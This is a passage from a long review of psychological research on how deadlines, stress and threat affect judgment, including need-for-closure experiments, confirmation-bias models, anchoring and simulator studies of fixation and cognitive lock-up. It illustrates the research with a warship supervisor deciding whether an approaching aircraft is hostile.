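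Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, simulated a related conflict. Members of groups of up to 50 decided whether a danger was present, could see the choices of those who had already decided, and lost up to four times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. When large groups shared their payoffs equally, simulated evolution produced no "better safe than sorry" bias, because a few early false alarms could lead the whole group to make the same mistake. When each member's payoff depended only on their own decision, members evolved stronger biases and the group did worse. Unlike airline passengers, the people harmed by this bias were group members who made their own decisions.

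The inputs are also mostly guesses. Johnson and colleagues note that people rarely know the true probabilities, and the worked example is sensitive to small errors in them. If sparing an attacker is five times worse than the opposite error, a supervisor who puts the chance of hostility at 0.5 should wait for the cue only if the risk of a strike is less than about 7 per cent. At 0.6 the limit falls to 0.7 per cent, and at 0.65 waiting is never worthwhile. No crew can judge a pilot's intentions that finely in five minutes. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter, and in which direction, than for settling a close case.

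A ship can also turn away while it waits, which can lose less than either firing or waiting on course. With equal costs and a 60 per cent chance that a hostile aircraft strikes during the next minute, firing loses 0.40 and waiting loses 0.46. If turning away loses 0.05 in time and position but cuts the chance of a strike to 20 per cent, turning and waiting together lose about 0.30.

A warning can help because the aircraft's response can be a better cue. Suppose that 90 per cent of harmless aircraft would turn away when warned, but only 2 per cent of attackers would. Even if sparing an attacker were five times worse than shooting down a harmless aircraft, waiting for the response would be worthwhile until the risk of a strike reached 10 per cent. With the weather-radar cue, that limit was below 1 per cent. The gain shrinks if many harmless pilots cannot hear the warning. Still, a calculation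 that favours firing immediately may have left out an easy, reversible step such as a warning.

### Acting without closing one's mind

None of these models justifies ignoring evidence that arrives after the supervisor has committed. A deadline lowers the amount of evidence needed to act, but it does not make later evidence less informative. A supervisor who fires when the probability of a threat is 0.6 should still believe there is a 40 per cent chance that the aircraft is harmless. A benign cue that arrives ten seconds after the launch is as informative as it would have been before, and the supervisor can still act on it if the missile can be destroyed in flight.

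*Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction*, a study of decisions made while one type of brain receptor is underactive, models commitment to an answer separately from the final choice. At some point in a series of observations, the simulated person commits to whichever answer is ahead and from then on adds up only the evidence that agrees with it. This is a mathematical version of freezing, and it can happen well before the person acts.

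Freezing also removes the value of waiting. In the first version of the example, an open-minded supervisor who waits loses 0.14 + 0.54d. A supervisor who has frozen on "hostile" will fire whatever the cue shows, and so loses 0.40 + 0.6d by waiting. That is never better than firing immediately, and the extra time helps only an attacker.

### Could some confirmation bias be useful?

Several recent papers defend confirmation bias itself, though they do not all defend the same thing. Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, simulated agents that decided on one piece of evidence, received a second, and could then change their minds. The biased agents gave the second piece more weight if it agreed with their decision and less if it did not. A strong bias cut accuracy from 85 per cent to about 77 per cent. The bias did the most harm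 when the first evidence was weak and the second reliable, as when a supervisor gets a hasty label first and a clear view of the aircraft's behaviour later.

Other agents were biased only to the extent that they were confident. They beat unbiased agents when their confidence was an exceptionally good guide to whether they were right, and did worse when it was a poor one. In the simulations where they won, however, they based their confidence on information that the unbiased agents never used, so the bias alone does not explain their advantage. Such reliable confidence is also hard to achieve for a supervisor with a strong need for closure, who may feel surer after examining less.

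In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated learners that repeatedly chose between two options and saw one another's rewards. Giving confirming results three times the weight of contrary ones raised earnings in most conditions, but a stronger bias could leave a group stuck at lower performance. These learners had 100 or more tries with feedback after each, whereas a crew has one aircraft to identify and may learn what it was only after firing.

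The newest defence concerns which evidence to seek. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) consider someone who must choose between two hypotheses and can pick a source of information, much as a reader picks a newspaper with a known slant. Using mathematics from quantum theory, they show that the source most likely to prevent a wrong choice leans towards the hypothesis the person already favours, and that it leans further when the person's belief is stronger.

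This justifies stubbornness less than it seems to. In Brody and colleagues' model, a source that leans fully towards a hypothesis always answers "yes" if the hypothesis is true, so a single "no" refutes it. The person must also update correctly on whatever the source reports. By the same logic, a supervisor who suspects an attack would look for something that an attacker would almost never show, such as the weather-radar signal, and take it seriously if it appeared. The argument supports choosing that check, but not explaining away its result.

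*A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* offers another explanation, with models in which the bias is a by-product of shortcuts the brain takes because exact calculation is too hard. On this view, the shortcuts may be worth taking even though the bias they produce is a drawback.

*Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* suggests that sticking to a decision has the benefit of keeping later judgments consistent when memory of the evidence is unreliable. People who had assigned something to a category then estimated its exact value as if the category were certainly correct. They did the same when the experimenters told them the category. The task was a simple perceptual one, unlike the work in a ship's control room, but the result raises the possibility that a supervisor could treat a machine's "hostile"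 label as a decision already made.

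## Laboratory experiments on deadlines and stress

Researchers can test whether a deadline makes people settle on a conclusion too early by giving two groups the same evidence and hurrying only one. Psychologists have done this since the early 1980s, mostly with students who judged strangers, school essays or odds. Nobody in these experiments faced an attacker, but the researchers could separately vary factors that occur together on a ship, such as the order of the evidence, the shortage of time and the fear of being wrong.

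### Impressions, grades and odds

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. They varied whether participants had to hurry and whether they expected their judgment to be evaluated. If need-for-closure theory is right, hurried people should cling to their first idea, and people who fear evaluation should be more willing to drop it.

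One experiment on first impressions measured the primacy effect, in which early facts influence a judgment too much. The effect is present if people think better of someone when favourable facts come before unfavourable ones than when the same facts come in reverse order. Kruglanski reports that it grew under time pressure and shrank among participants who expected to answer for their judgment. That fits freezing, but the same result could occur if hurried participants skimmed the later facts rather than reading and dismissing them.

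In another experiment, trainee teachers graded the same composition, supposedly written by an eighth-grade pupil. Some believed the pupil's surname was Blumenthal, which suggests an Ashkenazi family with European roots, and others believed it was Aboutbul, which suggests a Sephardi family from the Middle East or North Africa. Israeli stereotypes about academic ability favoured the Ashkenazi pupil. The composition generally received 17 points fewer out of 100 under the name Aboutbul. The gap disappeared among trainees who feared evaluation and had no time pressure.

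The surname resembles a machine's label because it suggests a verdict before anyone has weighed the details. But unlike a reliable system's label, it was not evidence about the work being graded, so any influence on the grade was an error. The grading experiment suggests that people rely more on ready-made categories when they are in a hurry, but it does not show how much reliance is too much when the category is informative.

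Kruglanski thinks a heightened need for closure may have contributed to the death of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant whom four New York police officers killed in 1999, firing 41 shots. It was 12.45 a.m., the street was badly lit and the officers may have been tired. These conditions could have raised their need for closure and increased the influence of a stereotype of Black men as dangerous. This is a guess about one event, because nobody measured what the officers wanted or thought.

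In the experiment on numerical anchoring, participants chose the likelier of two events, some of which were compound. People often estimate the chance of a compound event by starting from the chance of one part and adjusting too little. They therefore overestimate the chance of events that need several things to happen and underestimate the chance of events that need only one of several. For example, if each draw from a bag has a 90 per cent chance of being red, the chance of seven reds in a row is only 48 per cent, but a person who starts from 90 is likely to give a much higher estimate. Time pressure made such errors larger, and having to answer for the judgment made them smaller.

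An attack is also a compound event. Suppose the aircraft must be military, be armed, have found the ship and have orders to strike. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of being true once the earlier ones are, the chance of an attack is 41 per cent. A hurried supervisor who starts from 80 per cent will probably overestimate the chance of an attack.

Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would make more difference to people who feared evaluation than to people who did not. People with nothing to fear from a mistake may not think very hard even when they have time, so a deadline would change their thinking little. The bias in the grades disappeared when people feared evaluation and had ample time, which fits this idea. A ship's supervisor has good reason to fear a mistake, but that fear may do little good without time to act on it.

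Freund, Kruglanski and Schpitzajzen (1985) reported three more experiments on first impressions in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*. They called these "constructive replications", meaning tests of the same idea with partly different methods. They raised the need for closure by either imposing time pressure or asking for one overall judgment instead of several separate ones. They raised the fear of error by either leading participants to expect an evaluation or pointing out that a mistake could harm the person they were judging. Primacy effects changed as predicted in all three experiments. Heaton and Kruglanski (1991) again found stronger primacy under time pressure, in a study with 58 participants.

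Two of the 1985 methods are relevant to air defence. The prospect of harming another person, which is closer to the supervisor's situation than the prospect of a poor evaluation, also made people less attached to their first impression. The request for an overall judgment suggests a risk in display design. A system that requires a single answer, "hostile" or "not hostile", could strengthen the influence of the first cue even without a deadline, whereas separate questions about identity, type and intent might weaken it. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments used such a display.

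### What people look for when they want an answer

In 1987, Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski directly measured how much people look before reaching a judgment. They showed participants barely visible digits on a tachistoscope, a device that flashes an image very briefly, and let them repeat the flash as often as they liked. To raise the need for closure, they told some participants that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions. They told others to be accurate and offered them extra credit for getting nine out of ten digits right. A third group heard neither message. According to Kruglanski, the participants told about clear-cut opinions looked least often, those told to be accurate looked most often, and the third group fell in between.

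In a companion experiment, participants saw enlarged photographs, taken from odd angles, of parts of ordinary objects such as a comb or a toothbrush. They listed everything the object might be before choosing an answer. Those with a raised need for closure listed the fewest possibilities, and those who wanted to avoid a hasty answer listed the most.

Neither task had a deadline, so lack of time cannot explain the results. The extra credit complicates the digit experiment, because people may look longer just because accuracy is rewarded. This problem does not affect the comparison between the neutral participants and those who had heard praise of clear opinions, although the second group may have guessed how the experimenters wanted them to behave.

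A need for closure can also change which facts people ask for. In 1988 Kruglanski and Mayseless had participants judge whether someone belonged to a certain profession. If the question was whether a man was an architect, people with a raised need for closure tended to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity. People who wanted to avoid closure tended to ask about features that distinguish architects from, say, painters, such as mathematical ability.

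A supervisor could make the same mistake with a "hostile" label by confirming the aircraft's speed and heading, which many airliners share with attackers, and never looking for a weather radar. Counting a crew's checks would not show whether those checks could distinguish an airliner from an attacker.

People who search less for information do not seem to feel less sure. Kruglanski lists experiments in which confidence rose after praise for clear opinions, under time pressure, during a dull task and in a noisy room. In the noise experiment, which Kruglanski, Webster and Klem published in 1993, mock jurors without a firm view became easier to persuade, while those with one became harder. This is the most direct evidence that seizing and freezing are separate, since neither general gullibility nor general stubbornness would produce both results.

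Limited mental capacity might also explain the jurors' behavior. A juror who cannot think because of the noise could adopt a partner's opinion when he has none and fall back on his own when he does. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against simple stubbornness than it is evidence that the jurors wanted closure.

Donna Webster's experiments of the same year avoid part of this difficulty because she used boredom, which should not use up mental capacity the way noise might. Participants heard a speech against student exchange programmes and judged whether the speaker meant it. Some believed that she had chosen her position, and others believed that she had little choice. Webster told some participants that they would watch a comedy next, which made the present task seem dull, and told others that they would watch a statistics lecture, which made the present task seem attractive.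 Those expecting the comedy were more inclined to take the speech as the speaker's real opinion.

In another experiment, Webster first suggested to participants that people in a study often write what they think the experimenter wants. Bored participants then leaned towards that explanation instead, so the need for closure had strengthened whichever explanation came to mind first, not a particular kind.

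When participants learned that the writer favoured exchange programmes, they mostly attributed her critical essay to the experimenter's influence, whether or not they were bored. When they learned that she opposed the programmes, her own opinion was a good explanation for the essay, but bored participants were still more inclined than the others to keep to the suggested explanation, the experimenter's influence.

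Chiu, Hong, Menon and Morris (1999) found a similar pattern with a deadline. Chinese and American participants read about cattle that broke out of an enclosure and hit a farmer. Without much time pressure, the two groups explained the event similarly. Under high time pressure, the Chinese participants put more weight on the character of a herd, while the Americans put more weight on the character of a single bull. Each group gave the kind of explanation more common in its culture. If the same holds for aircraft, a deadline should strengthen a first "harmless" label as readily as a first "hostile" one.

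Some of the best evidence that time pressure makes people resist revising their beliefs comes from studies of bargaining. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies in which negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent and were less likely to give up a false belief that one side could gain only what the other lost. As a result, they reached poorer agreements. The analysis attributed these effects to a higher need for closure, so the studies bear more directly on the theory than an experiment that only counts mistakes.

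### Danger without a deadline

A threat can cut short people's search through their options even when they have no deadline. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some were put under stress they could control, some under stress they could not control, and the rest under no stress. The stressed participants more often answered before considering all the available options, and they scanned the options less systematically. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. How participants scanned the options was also correlated with whether they answered correctly.

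This looks like a pure case of premature commitment, since the only drawback of looking again was spending a little longer in an unpleasant situation. But that drawback may matter, because if answering seems likely to end the unpleasantness sooner, a person has a reason to answer early that has nothing to do with a desire for certainty.

In *Probabilistic Inferences Under Emotional Stress*, Wichary, Mata and Rieskamp tested whether stress makes people search for more information, to reduce their uncertainty, or narrows their attention. They showed participants highly unpleasant pictures immediately before each decision and checked the effect with ratings and skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. The aroused participants searched less, seemed to concentrate on the most important information and chose simpler strategies. This is less worrying than neglecting information at random.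 A supervisor who checks only the three best cues may do nearly as well as one who checks ten, unless the contrary evidence is in the other seven.

However, *Does Fear Increase Search Effort in More Numerate People?* describes the effects of negative emotion on search as mixed, with fearful participants exploring more in some studies. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, a review of how people choose decision strategies, notes that very few studies had examined emotion and search before a decision.

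A shorter search can sometimes lead to better decisions. In 1997, Johnston, Driskell and Salas compared a systematic style of deciding with a hurried one, in which people looked at information selectively and did not go back over their choice. People using the hurried style did better on a simulated naval task, where many cues arrive quickly and a person who reviews every option can fall behind. The students who skipped options had all the time they wanted, so skipping options gave them no such benefit.

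### Does threat make bad news easier to believe?

Experiments usually find that people demand more evidence before they accept unwelcome news. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), whose work Kruglanski describes, asked participants to decide which of two students was more intelligent. Participants knew that they would later work with the student they chose. They wanted more evidence before deciding that an unlikeable student was the more intelligent one than before deciding that he was the less intelligent one.

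Ditto and Lopez then used a fictitious medical condition. Participants who believed that a test had found an enzyme deficiency took longer to accept that the test was complete. In a further experiment, all participants were told that they had a certain enzyme, but some heard that it protected against pancreatic disease and others that it made the disease more likely. Those who heard that it made the disease more likely listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have distorted the result.

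In a 1998 experiment by Ditto and colleagues, participants who received a bad test result examined it more closely than those who received a good one, but they did not simply deny it. Those with the bad result rated the test as fairly inaccurate if they had heard that false readings were common, but accepted it if they had heard that false readings were rare. Those with the good result thought the test equally accurate either way.

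Another of their experiments suggests that a second task can weaken this scrutiny. Men who received an unflattering evaluation from a woman normally took into account that the experimenter had told her to dwell on their faults, but they did not when they had to count letters at the same time. A supervisor might therefore question an unwelcome "hostile" label when the screen is quiet but accept it when there are a dozen tracks to watch.

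Threat may have a similar effect. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told 19 people they would soon give a speech in front of judges and gave them hard arithmetic problems. Another 16 expected to write an essay that nobody would judge. All 35 estimated their risk of each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary, then saw the actual rate for people like them and estimated again. A rate lower than the person's first estimate counted as good news, and a higher rate counted as bad news.

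The control group adjusted their estimates more closely to good news than to bad. The threatened group treated the two about equally, because they took more account of bad news than the controls did. The groups' responses to bad news differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, though with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5. The two groups remembered the rates about equally well, so they seem to have differed in how they used the information rather than in whether they took it in.

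Garrett and colleagues also tested 28 firefighters in Colorado, who did the task online while on duty. The more anxious firefighters took more account of bad news. Firefighters face a more realistic danger than an embarrassing speech, but this group did the task at the station between calls, and the researchers did not control who was anxious.

*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (Globig, Witte and colleagues, 2021) found that the same laboratory threat changed how people judged incoming evidence. Participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and decided whether they were in a factory that made 60 per cent televisions or one that made 60 per cent telephones. Being in one factory earned them points and being in the other lost them points, whatever they answered, and a correct answer earned extra points. They could watch as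 long as they wished. Each item is weak evidence, so even a lead of three televisions over telephones justifies only 77 per cent confidence in the television factory.

Among the 83 people in the analysis, controls correctly identified the winning factory 80 per cent of the time and the losing one 72 per cent of the time. Threatened participants scored 76 and 77 per cent, respectively. Threat reduced the share of bad signs participants needed before deciding that the factory was the losing one, but it did not reduce the number of items they saw before answering. In the researchers' model, bad evidence shifted threatened participants' judgments faster, but they did not start out more pessimistic.

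In both experiments, threat led people to treat good and bad news roughly equally, and in the factory task they were about as accurate overall as the controls. This differs from seizing, which would have shortened the search, and from a bias towards "hostile". A supervisor under mild threat might simply lose a reluctance to believe in an attack. Neither experiment can show whether mortal danger would shift the balance further.

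Later work complicates the explanation. *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* also found that people gave good and bad news equal weight during the COVID-19 pandemic, but changes in anxiety did not explain this. *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect* reports the opposite effect. People who had just been through a stressful social evaluation updated their beliefs about themselves in a flattering direction, while unstressed people gave more weight to bad news. Participants in the speech experiments were still waiting to speak, so perhaps people prepare for the worst beforehand and console themselves afterwards. A crew in the middle of an engagement is closer to the people still waiting.

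The effect of deadlines on risk-taking also varies. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5 per cent of the effects and reduced it in the rest. The result also depended on whether researchers compared a deadline with no deadline or a tight deadline with a loose one. It is unclear which of the supervisor's choices is the risky one, since firing endangers a possible airliner and waiting endangers the ship.

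### Stubborn or too easily moved

*Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of York, used a virtual world in which the danger was part of the decision rather than a distraction from it. Threatened participants took longer to improve and scored lower in the final trials. But they were less likely to repeat a choice regardless of its results, and they responded more to short-term rewards. This is closer to the opposite of freezing, which would make people stick to a choice after it stops working.

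A second task required participants to learn which option was better when the answer could change. Under threat they had a higher learning rate, which is the share of the gap between expected and actual outcomes that is used to update a belief. If someone thinks an option works 80 per cent of the time and it then fails, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the estimate to 64 per cent, and a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 40 per cent. Rapid learning helps if the situation has changed but hurts if the failure was due to chance. Threatened participants also more consistently chose the option they currently believed was best.

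Laycock takes this as evidence against "threat rigidity", the idea that danger makes people fall back on fixed responses. A supervisor with the same tendency would tend to give too much weight to the latest evidence rather than stick to an early judgment, and might drop a correct "harmless" judgment after one slight turn towards the ship. The comparison is limited because Laycock's participants made repeated choices and saw the results, whereas an air-defence crew may get no feedback until it has fired.

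Trapp and Vilares (2020), in *Bayesian decision-making under stress-preserved weighting of prior and likelihood information*, studied simpler perceptual decisions after a stress test that combines cold with social evaluation. They found that stress did not change how people weighted prior knowledge against new evidence, whereas freezing would have shifted the weight towards prior knowledge. Perceptual decisions may be too basic to reveal a need for closure, but the result shows that stress does not always make people overweight what they already believe.

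Laycock's findings on fear of evaluation also conflict with Kruglanski and Freund's 1983 experiments. In Laycock's studies, which included experienced and early-career military personnel, people who worried about negative evaluation were less motivated to engage with complex problems. Kruglanski and Freund had found that people who expected to be evaluated held less firmly to their first ideas. The results may differ depending on whether people think careful thought or a firm answer will impress the evaluator.

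### The replication record

No independent team appears to have directly repeated the 1983 experiments. The 1985 and 1991 studies changed the methods and came from the same circle of researchers, as did the 1996 experiment that used mental fatigue to raise the need for closure. There also seems to be no meta-analysis of how deadlines affect primacy or stereotyping. Agreement across several methods gives the findings some support, but it does not rule out bias from design or analysis habits that the researchers share.

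The samples were also small for the number of groups being compared. Time pressure, fear of evaluation and surname each had two conditions, which makes eight groups, with about 18 trainees in each if all 144 took part and the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of nearly one standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates, so the 17-point gap in grades is probably a poor guide to the size of the bias elsewhere.

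Newer work on the need for closure does not always provide stronger evidence. In Kossowska and colleagues' colour-naming task, neither time pressure nor the instruction to value quick answers had a statistically significant effect on distraction by itself. The effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the 98 participants. *Disparate roads to certainty processing strategy choices under need for closure* (2018) describes a wider conflict between the early studies and a growing number that link a strong need for closure to more effort.

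Researchers have tested primacy itself more thoroughly, with discouraging results. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Solomon Asch's 1946 work on impressions. It records two as mixed, including a 2018 study by Sullivan that found a small primacy effect, and one as a failure. The failed attempt tested the special influence of words such as "warm" rather than the order of the evidence.

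*There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* reports a larger test with preregistered analyses, in which 1,395 people judged videos of 200 others in ten situations. Early behaviour did not influence their judgements more than later behaviour. A deadline might still create a primacy effect where there is normally none. The older experiments may also be a closer match to air defence, where cues arrive as separate readings, more like a list of adjectives than a video of someone's behaviour.

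The evidence for anchoring is much stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 effects and found an average of about 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. The effects varied widely between studies, so the average does not predict the size of the effect for a threat rating on a particular display.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* comes closest to testing the 1983 claim about pressure. It was preregistered, had 1,968 participants, and found that giving people something else to think about increased anchoring. Mental load is not the same as a deadline, however, and reduced mental capacity explains the result at least as well as a desire for closure does. Less informative anchors had less effect, which suggests that a label from a trusted system would influence people more than an arbitrary number would. Rewards for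 accuracy made little or no difference. If that holds outside the laboratory, high stakes alone will not keep a supervisor from anchoring on the first number on the screen.

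## Simulator studies of operators who fix on one fault or one explanation

Most laboratory experiments on deadlines give participants a fixed set of facts to judge, whereas a supervisor keeps receiving new evidence, some of which depends on the supervisor's own actions. Researchers have reproduced these conditions in simulated ships, cockpits, industrial plants and operating theatres, where new faults appear while the operator is still dealing with old ones. Some of these studies tested pilots or doctors, but others tested students with a few minutes' training, so the participants were not always representative of real operators.

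### Stuck on an explanation or on a task

A fixation error occurs when an operator keeps to one explanation of a changing situation even as contrary evidence arrives. Cognitive lock-up occurs when an operator stays with one fault or task and neglects a more urgent one. Much of the literature merges the two. For example, *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report on mistakes in complex work, uses "fixation" and "cognitive lockup" for the same thing.

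The usual example of lock-up is the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in 1972, which Mioch, Looije and Neerincx describe in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*. A warning about the landing gear led the pilot to abandon the landing, switch on the autopilot and work on the problem. The aircraft lost height, and he missed the alarms and a remark from air traffic control before it crashed. On this account, he missed the descent because he was not attending to his altitude, not because he had a wrong theory about it.

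Fixation error bears more directly on threat identification than lock-up does, because a threat hypothesis is an explanation of what an aircraft is doing. Lock-up matters when there are several tracks to watch, since a supervisor working on one may miss another starting to dive. Afterwards, the two errors can look alike, because in both a contrary cue appeared on the screen and nobody acted on it. An alarm that drew the supervisor back to the neglected track might end a lock-up, but it might not end a fixation, because the supervisor may already be looking at the cue and explaining it away.

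*Behind Human Error* uses the term "fixation" only when a person persists in a judgment over time and passes up real opportunities to revise it, and when the cause lies in how the situation unfolded, not just in ignorance. The first assessment is usually reasonable given what the person knew then. Real opportunities to revise it are hard to identify, though, because an investigator who knows the outcome can easily conclude that a cue should have alerted someone.

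### Three patterns of fixation

One of the three patterns De Keyser and Woods described in 1990 is "everything but that", in which operators consider many explanations but never the right one. A heart operation recounted in *Behind Human Error* comes close to this pattern. The doctors had set up an infusion device in a way that let a drug for lowering blood pressure run freely once they opened a valve. The device counted drops, so it detected none in the continuous stream and gave the same alarm as when the valve was shut. The doctors switched it off, which cut the power but not the flow, and then looked for other causes of the patient's falling blood pressure. Because they had switched the device off, they did not suspect it until its bag was nearly empty. The patient came to no lasting harm because the doctors treated the low pressure correctly without knowing its cause.

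In the pattern called "this and nothing else", people repeat one action or recheck one reading despite getting no result. *A Case Report From the Anesthesia Incident* describes clinicians who had trouble getting gas into a patient's lungs and kept trying to replace a breathing tube that was working normally. They could have found the fault by tracing the gas from the wall to the patient. A misplaced tube is the most common cause of such trouble, so their guess would usually have been right.

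In the remaining pattern, "everything is O.K.", the operator does not react to change at all. A supervisor who has classed an aircraft as an airliner might attribute its departure from the air route to bad weather, its descent to a poor reading and its turn towards the ship to chance. Such a supervisor has frozen on the hypothesis that the aircraft is harmless, which could get the crew killed.

A "garden path" problem invites fixation because strong early cues point to a plausible but wrong answer, and weaker cues that arrive later point to the right one. An airliner with a broken transponder flying fast towards a warship is an example if its climb and its weather radar show up only in the third minute. *Behind Human Error* attributes the resulting mistakes to applying a method that usually works to a case it does not suit. Ignoring a discrepant cue can also be correct, because many alarms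 are false, and an operator who investigates every one may never form a coherent picture.

*On Reducing Fixation Errors*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, warns that experienced professionals as well as trainees find these errors hard to notice and correct. According to *Behind Human Error*, breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation.

### Does a deadline make lock-up worse?

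If time pressure makes people want to resolve the problem they are working on, it should make them slower to switch to a more urgent one. Only two of five studies of lock-up varied time pressure, and their results conflict.

In 1989 Moray and Rotenberg studied the eye movements of people running a simulated heating and hydraulic plant with four subsystems. In one scenario a single subsystem failed. In another, a second subsystem failed before anyone could have dealt with the first. Mioch and colleagues report that participants took much longer to turn to the second fault than to the first. This shows that one fault can hold people's attention, but not that time pressure makes the problem worse, because Moray and Rotenberg did not compare different deadlines.

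Kerstholt and colleagues (1996) asked people to supervise four independent subsystems on a simulated ship. When one deviated from normal, participants had to request information, diagnose the cause and correct it. They could gain time by stabilising the faulty subsystem, but most did not. They dealt with the disturbances one after another and neglected to monitor the other subsystems while diagnosing, although individuals differed a good deal. The researchers varied the number of simultaneous disturbances and how often each subsystem failed, but not the deadline. Participants' failure to use an easy way to gain time suggests that a shortage of time was not their only difficulty. A warship's crew could make the same mistake by continuing to study an aircraft without first turning the ship away.

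Schreuder and Mioch, in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, tested deadlines directly in 2011. Their 46 participants, mostly students and research staff, fought fires on a simulated ship. For each fire they asked up to four questions, such as whether oil was burning, and then chose a treatment. While they were dealing with an ordinary fire, an urgent one broke out. They earned one point for putting out the ordinary fire and three for the urgent one, and lost the same number for failing to put it out. Participants did not know that finishing the ordinary fire first meant losing the urgent one.

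The urgent fire broke out while participants were dealing with an ordinary one, after they had asked either one question or three. The ordinary fire needed at least 88 per cent of the time available for it under high time pressure, and at most 40 per cent under low pressure. Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 43 per cent of cases after three questions, when the task was nearly complete, but in only 11 per cent after one. They also took longer to switch after three questions, averaging 5.9 seconds instead of 4.1. Time pressure had no detectable effect on either measure. Schreuder and Mioch had predicted that time pressure alone would have no effect, but they had expected it to increase the effect of being close to finishing, and it did not.

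The result is narrow because the only clock participants could see was for the ordinary fire, and it ran at a fixed rate. Schreuder and Mioch acknowledge that a deadline that changes as events unfold might have a different effect, and an approaching aircraft can speed up. Finishing the ordinary fire could also be a reasonable choice, since each question took about four seconds and a participant with one left could reasonably have hoped to put out both fires. But some people kept doing it after seeing how it turned out. Participants faced each situation twice, and although lock-up fell from 34 per cent of cases to 21 per cent, it was still more common when the task was nearly finished.

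The prediction found more support in a flight simulator study, *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, also from 2011. Sixteen pilots flew a realistic simulator while the researchers varied time pressure, the number of tasks and how close a task was to completion. They measured how long the pilots took to start a new high-priority task. Time pressure and a large number of tasks appeared to make lock-up more likely. Each pilot took part under several conditions, which makes a small study more sensitive, and the work was much closer to a supervisor's than asking set questions about fires. However, the researchers conclude only that lock-up "might partially be explained" by the combined load, so the contribution of time pressure alone remains uncertain.

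In Jipp's *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 participants monitored automated aircraft functions, and a second failure sometimes followed the first. Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster, and their advantage was larger for the second failure. Jipp did not vary time pressure, but cites earlier research in which it influenced lock-up.

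### Why people stay with the first task

Moray and Rotenberg attributed lock-up to limited mental capacity, and Jipp's results fit that account, but other results do not. In a series of fire-fighting experiments in 2004, Meij found that making the fires harder to diagnose did not increase lock-up. Schreuder and Mioch also describe a 2006 study by Grootjen and colleagues, in which people handled emergencies on a ship. Overloaded participants showed no lock-up and switched between tasks far more often than the best strategy required. Overload may therefore scatter some people's attention instead of narrowing it. This complicates the dispute over whether pressure changes people's motives or reduces their capacity, because reduced capacity does not have one predictable effect.

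Kerstholt's participants may have missed the second problem because they neglected their monitoring, but Meij's detected the second fire and still did not deal with it. The displays may explain this difference, since a fire appeared as a conspicuous symbol, while participants had to look for a deviation in a ship's subsystem. If so, a supervisor is more likely to overlook a slow change in a track's altitude than a new label, but could put off dealing with either.

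Another explanation is that people are slower and less accurate just after they change tasks, which discourages switching. Mioch and colleagues built this into a computer model of a pilot. The simulated pilot changes tasks only when the new task's priority exceeds the current one's by more than a set amount, called the switching cost. If the current task has a priority of 5 and the switching cost is 2, the new task needs a priority above 7. Priorities rise while tasks wait, so the pilot eventually switches. When the current work needs more than three-quarters of the available time, the model raises the switching cost. It therefore predicts that time pressure makes switching less likely, an effect Mioch did not find in the fire-fighting experiment a year later.

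Meij found some evidence that switching costs contribute to lock-up. Lock-up became less common when the benefits of switching plainly exceeded the costs, but participants wanted the costs to be disproportionately low before they would switch, and some still did not. Switching costs therefore don't fully explain lock-up, and the best-supported additional explanation is reluctance to leave a nearly finished task. In Meij's experiments, people who had already invested a lot in a task tended to stay if they were near the end and to abandon it if they were not. Unwillingness to waste past effort would have kept both groups on the task.

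Wanting to finish a task may sometimes be sensible. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Leroy in which 78 undergraduates worked on a word task and then appraised CVs. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure did better on the CVs than those who had not finished it or had finished without time pressure. Leroy's explanation is that finishing under time pressure gives people a sense of closure and frees them to concentrate on the next task. A person who stops before finishing may keep thinking about the unfinished work.

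These explanations are compatible. The preference for finishing has the clearest experimental evidence, but it is the hardest to apply to threat identification because identification has no fixed number of steps. How complete the task feels may depend on the display. A "hostile" label could make identification seem finished, so that the supervisor moves on to warnings and weapons without reconsidering what the aircraft is. None of these experiments tested this.

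### Acting in order to find out

Experiments on lock-up count a quick switch as a success. But Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, concluded that switching quickly can be a mistake when a person is choosing between explanations. They used a mathematical model based on Rudolph's study of 39 doctors training in anaesthesia.

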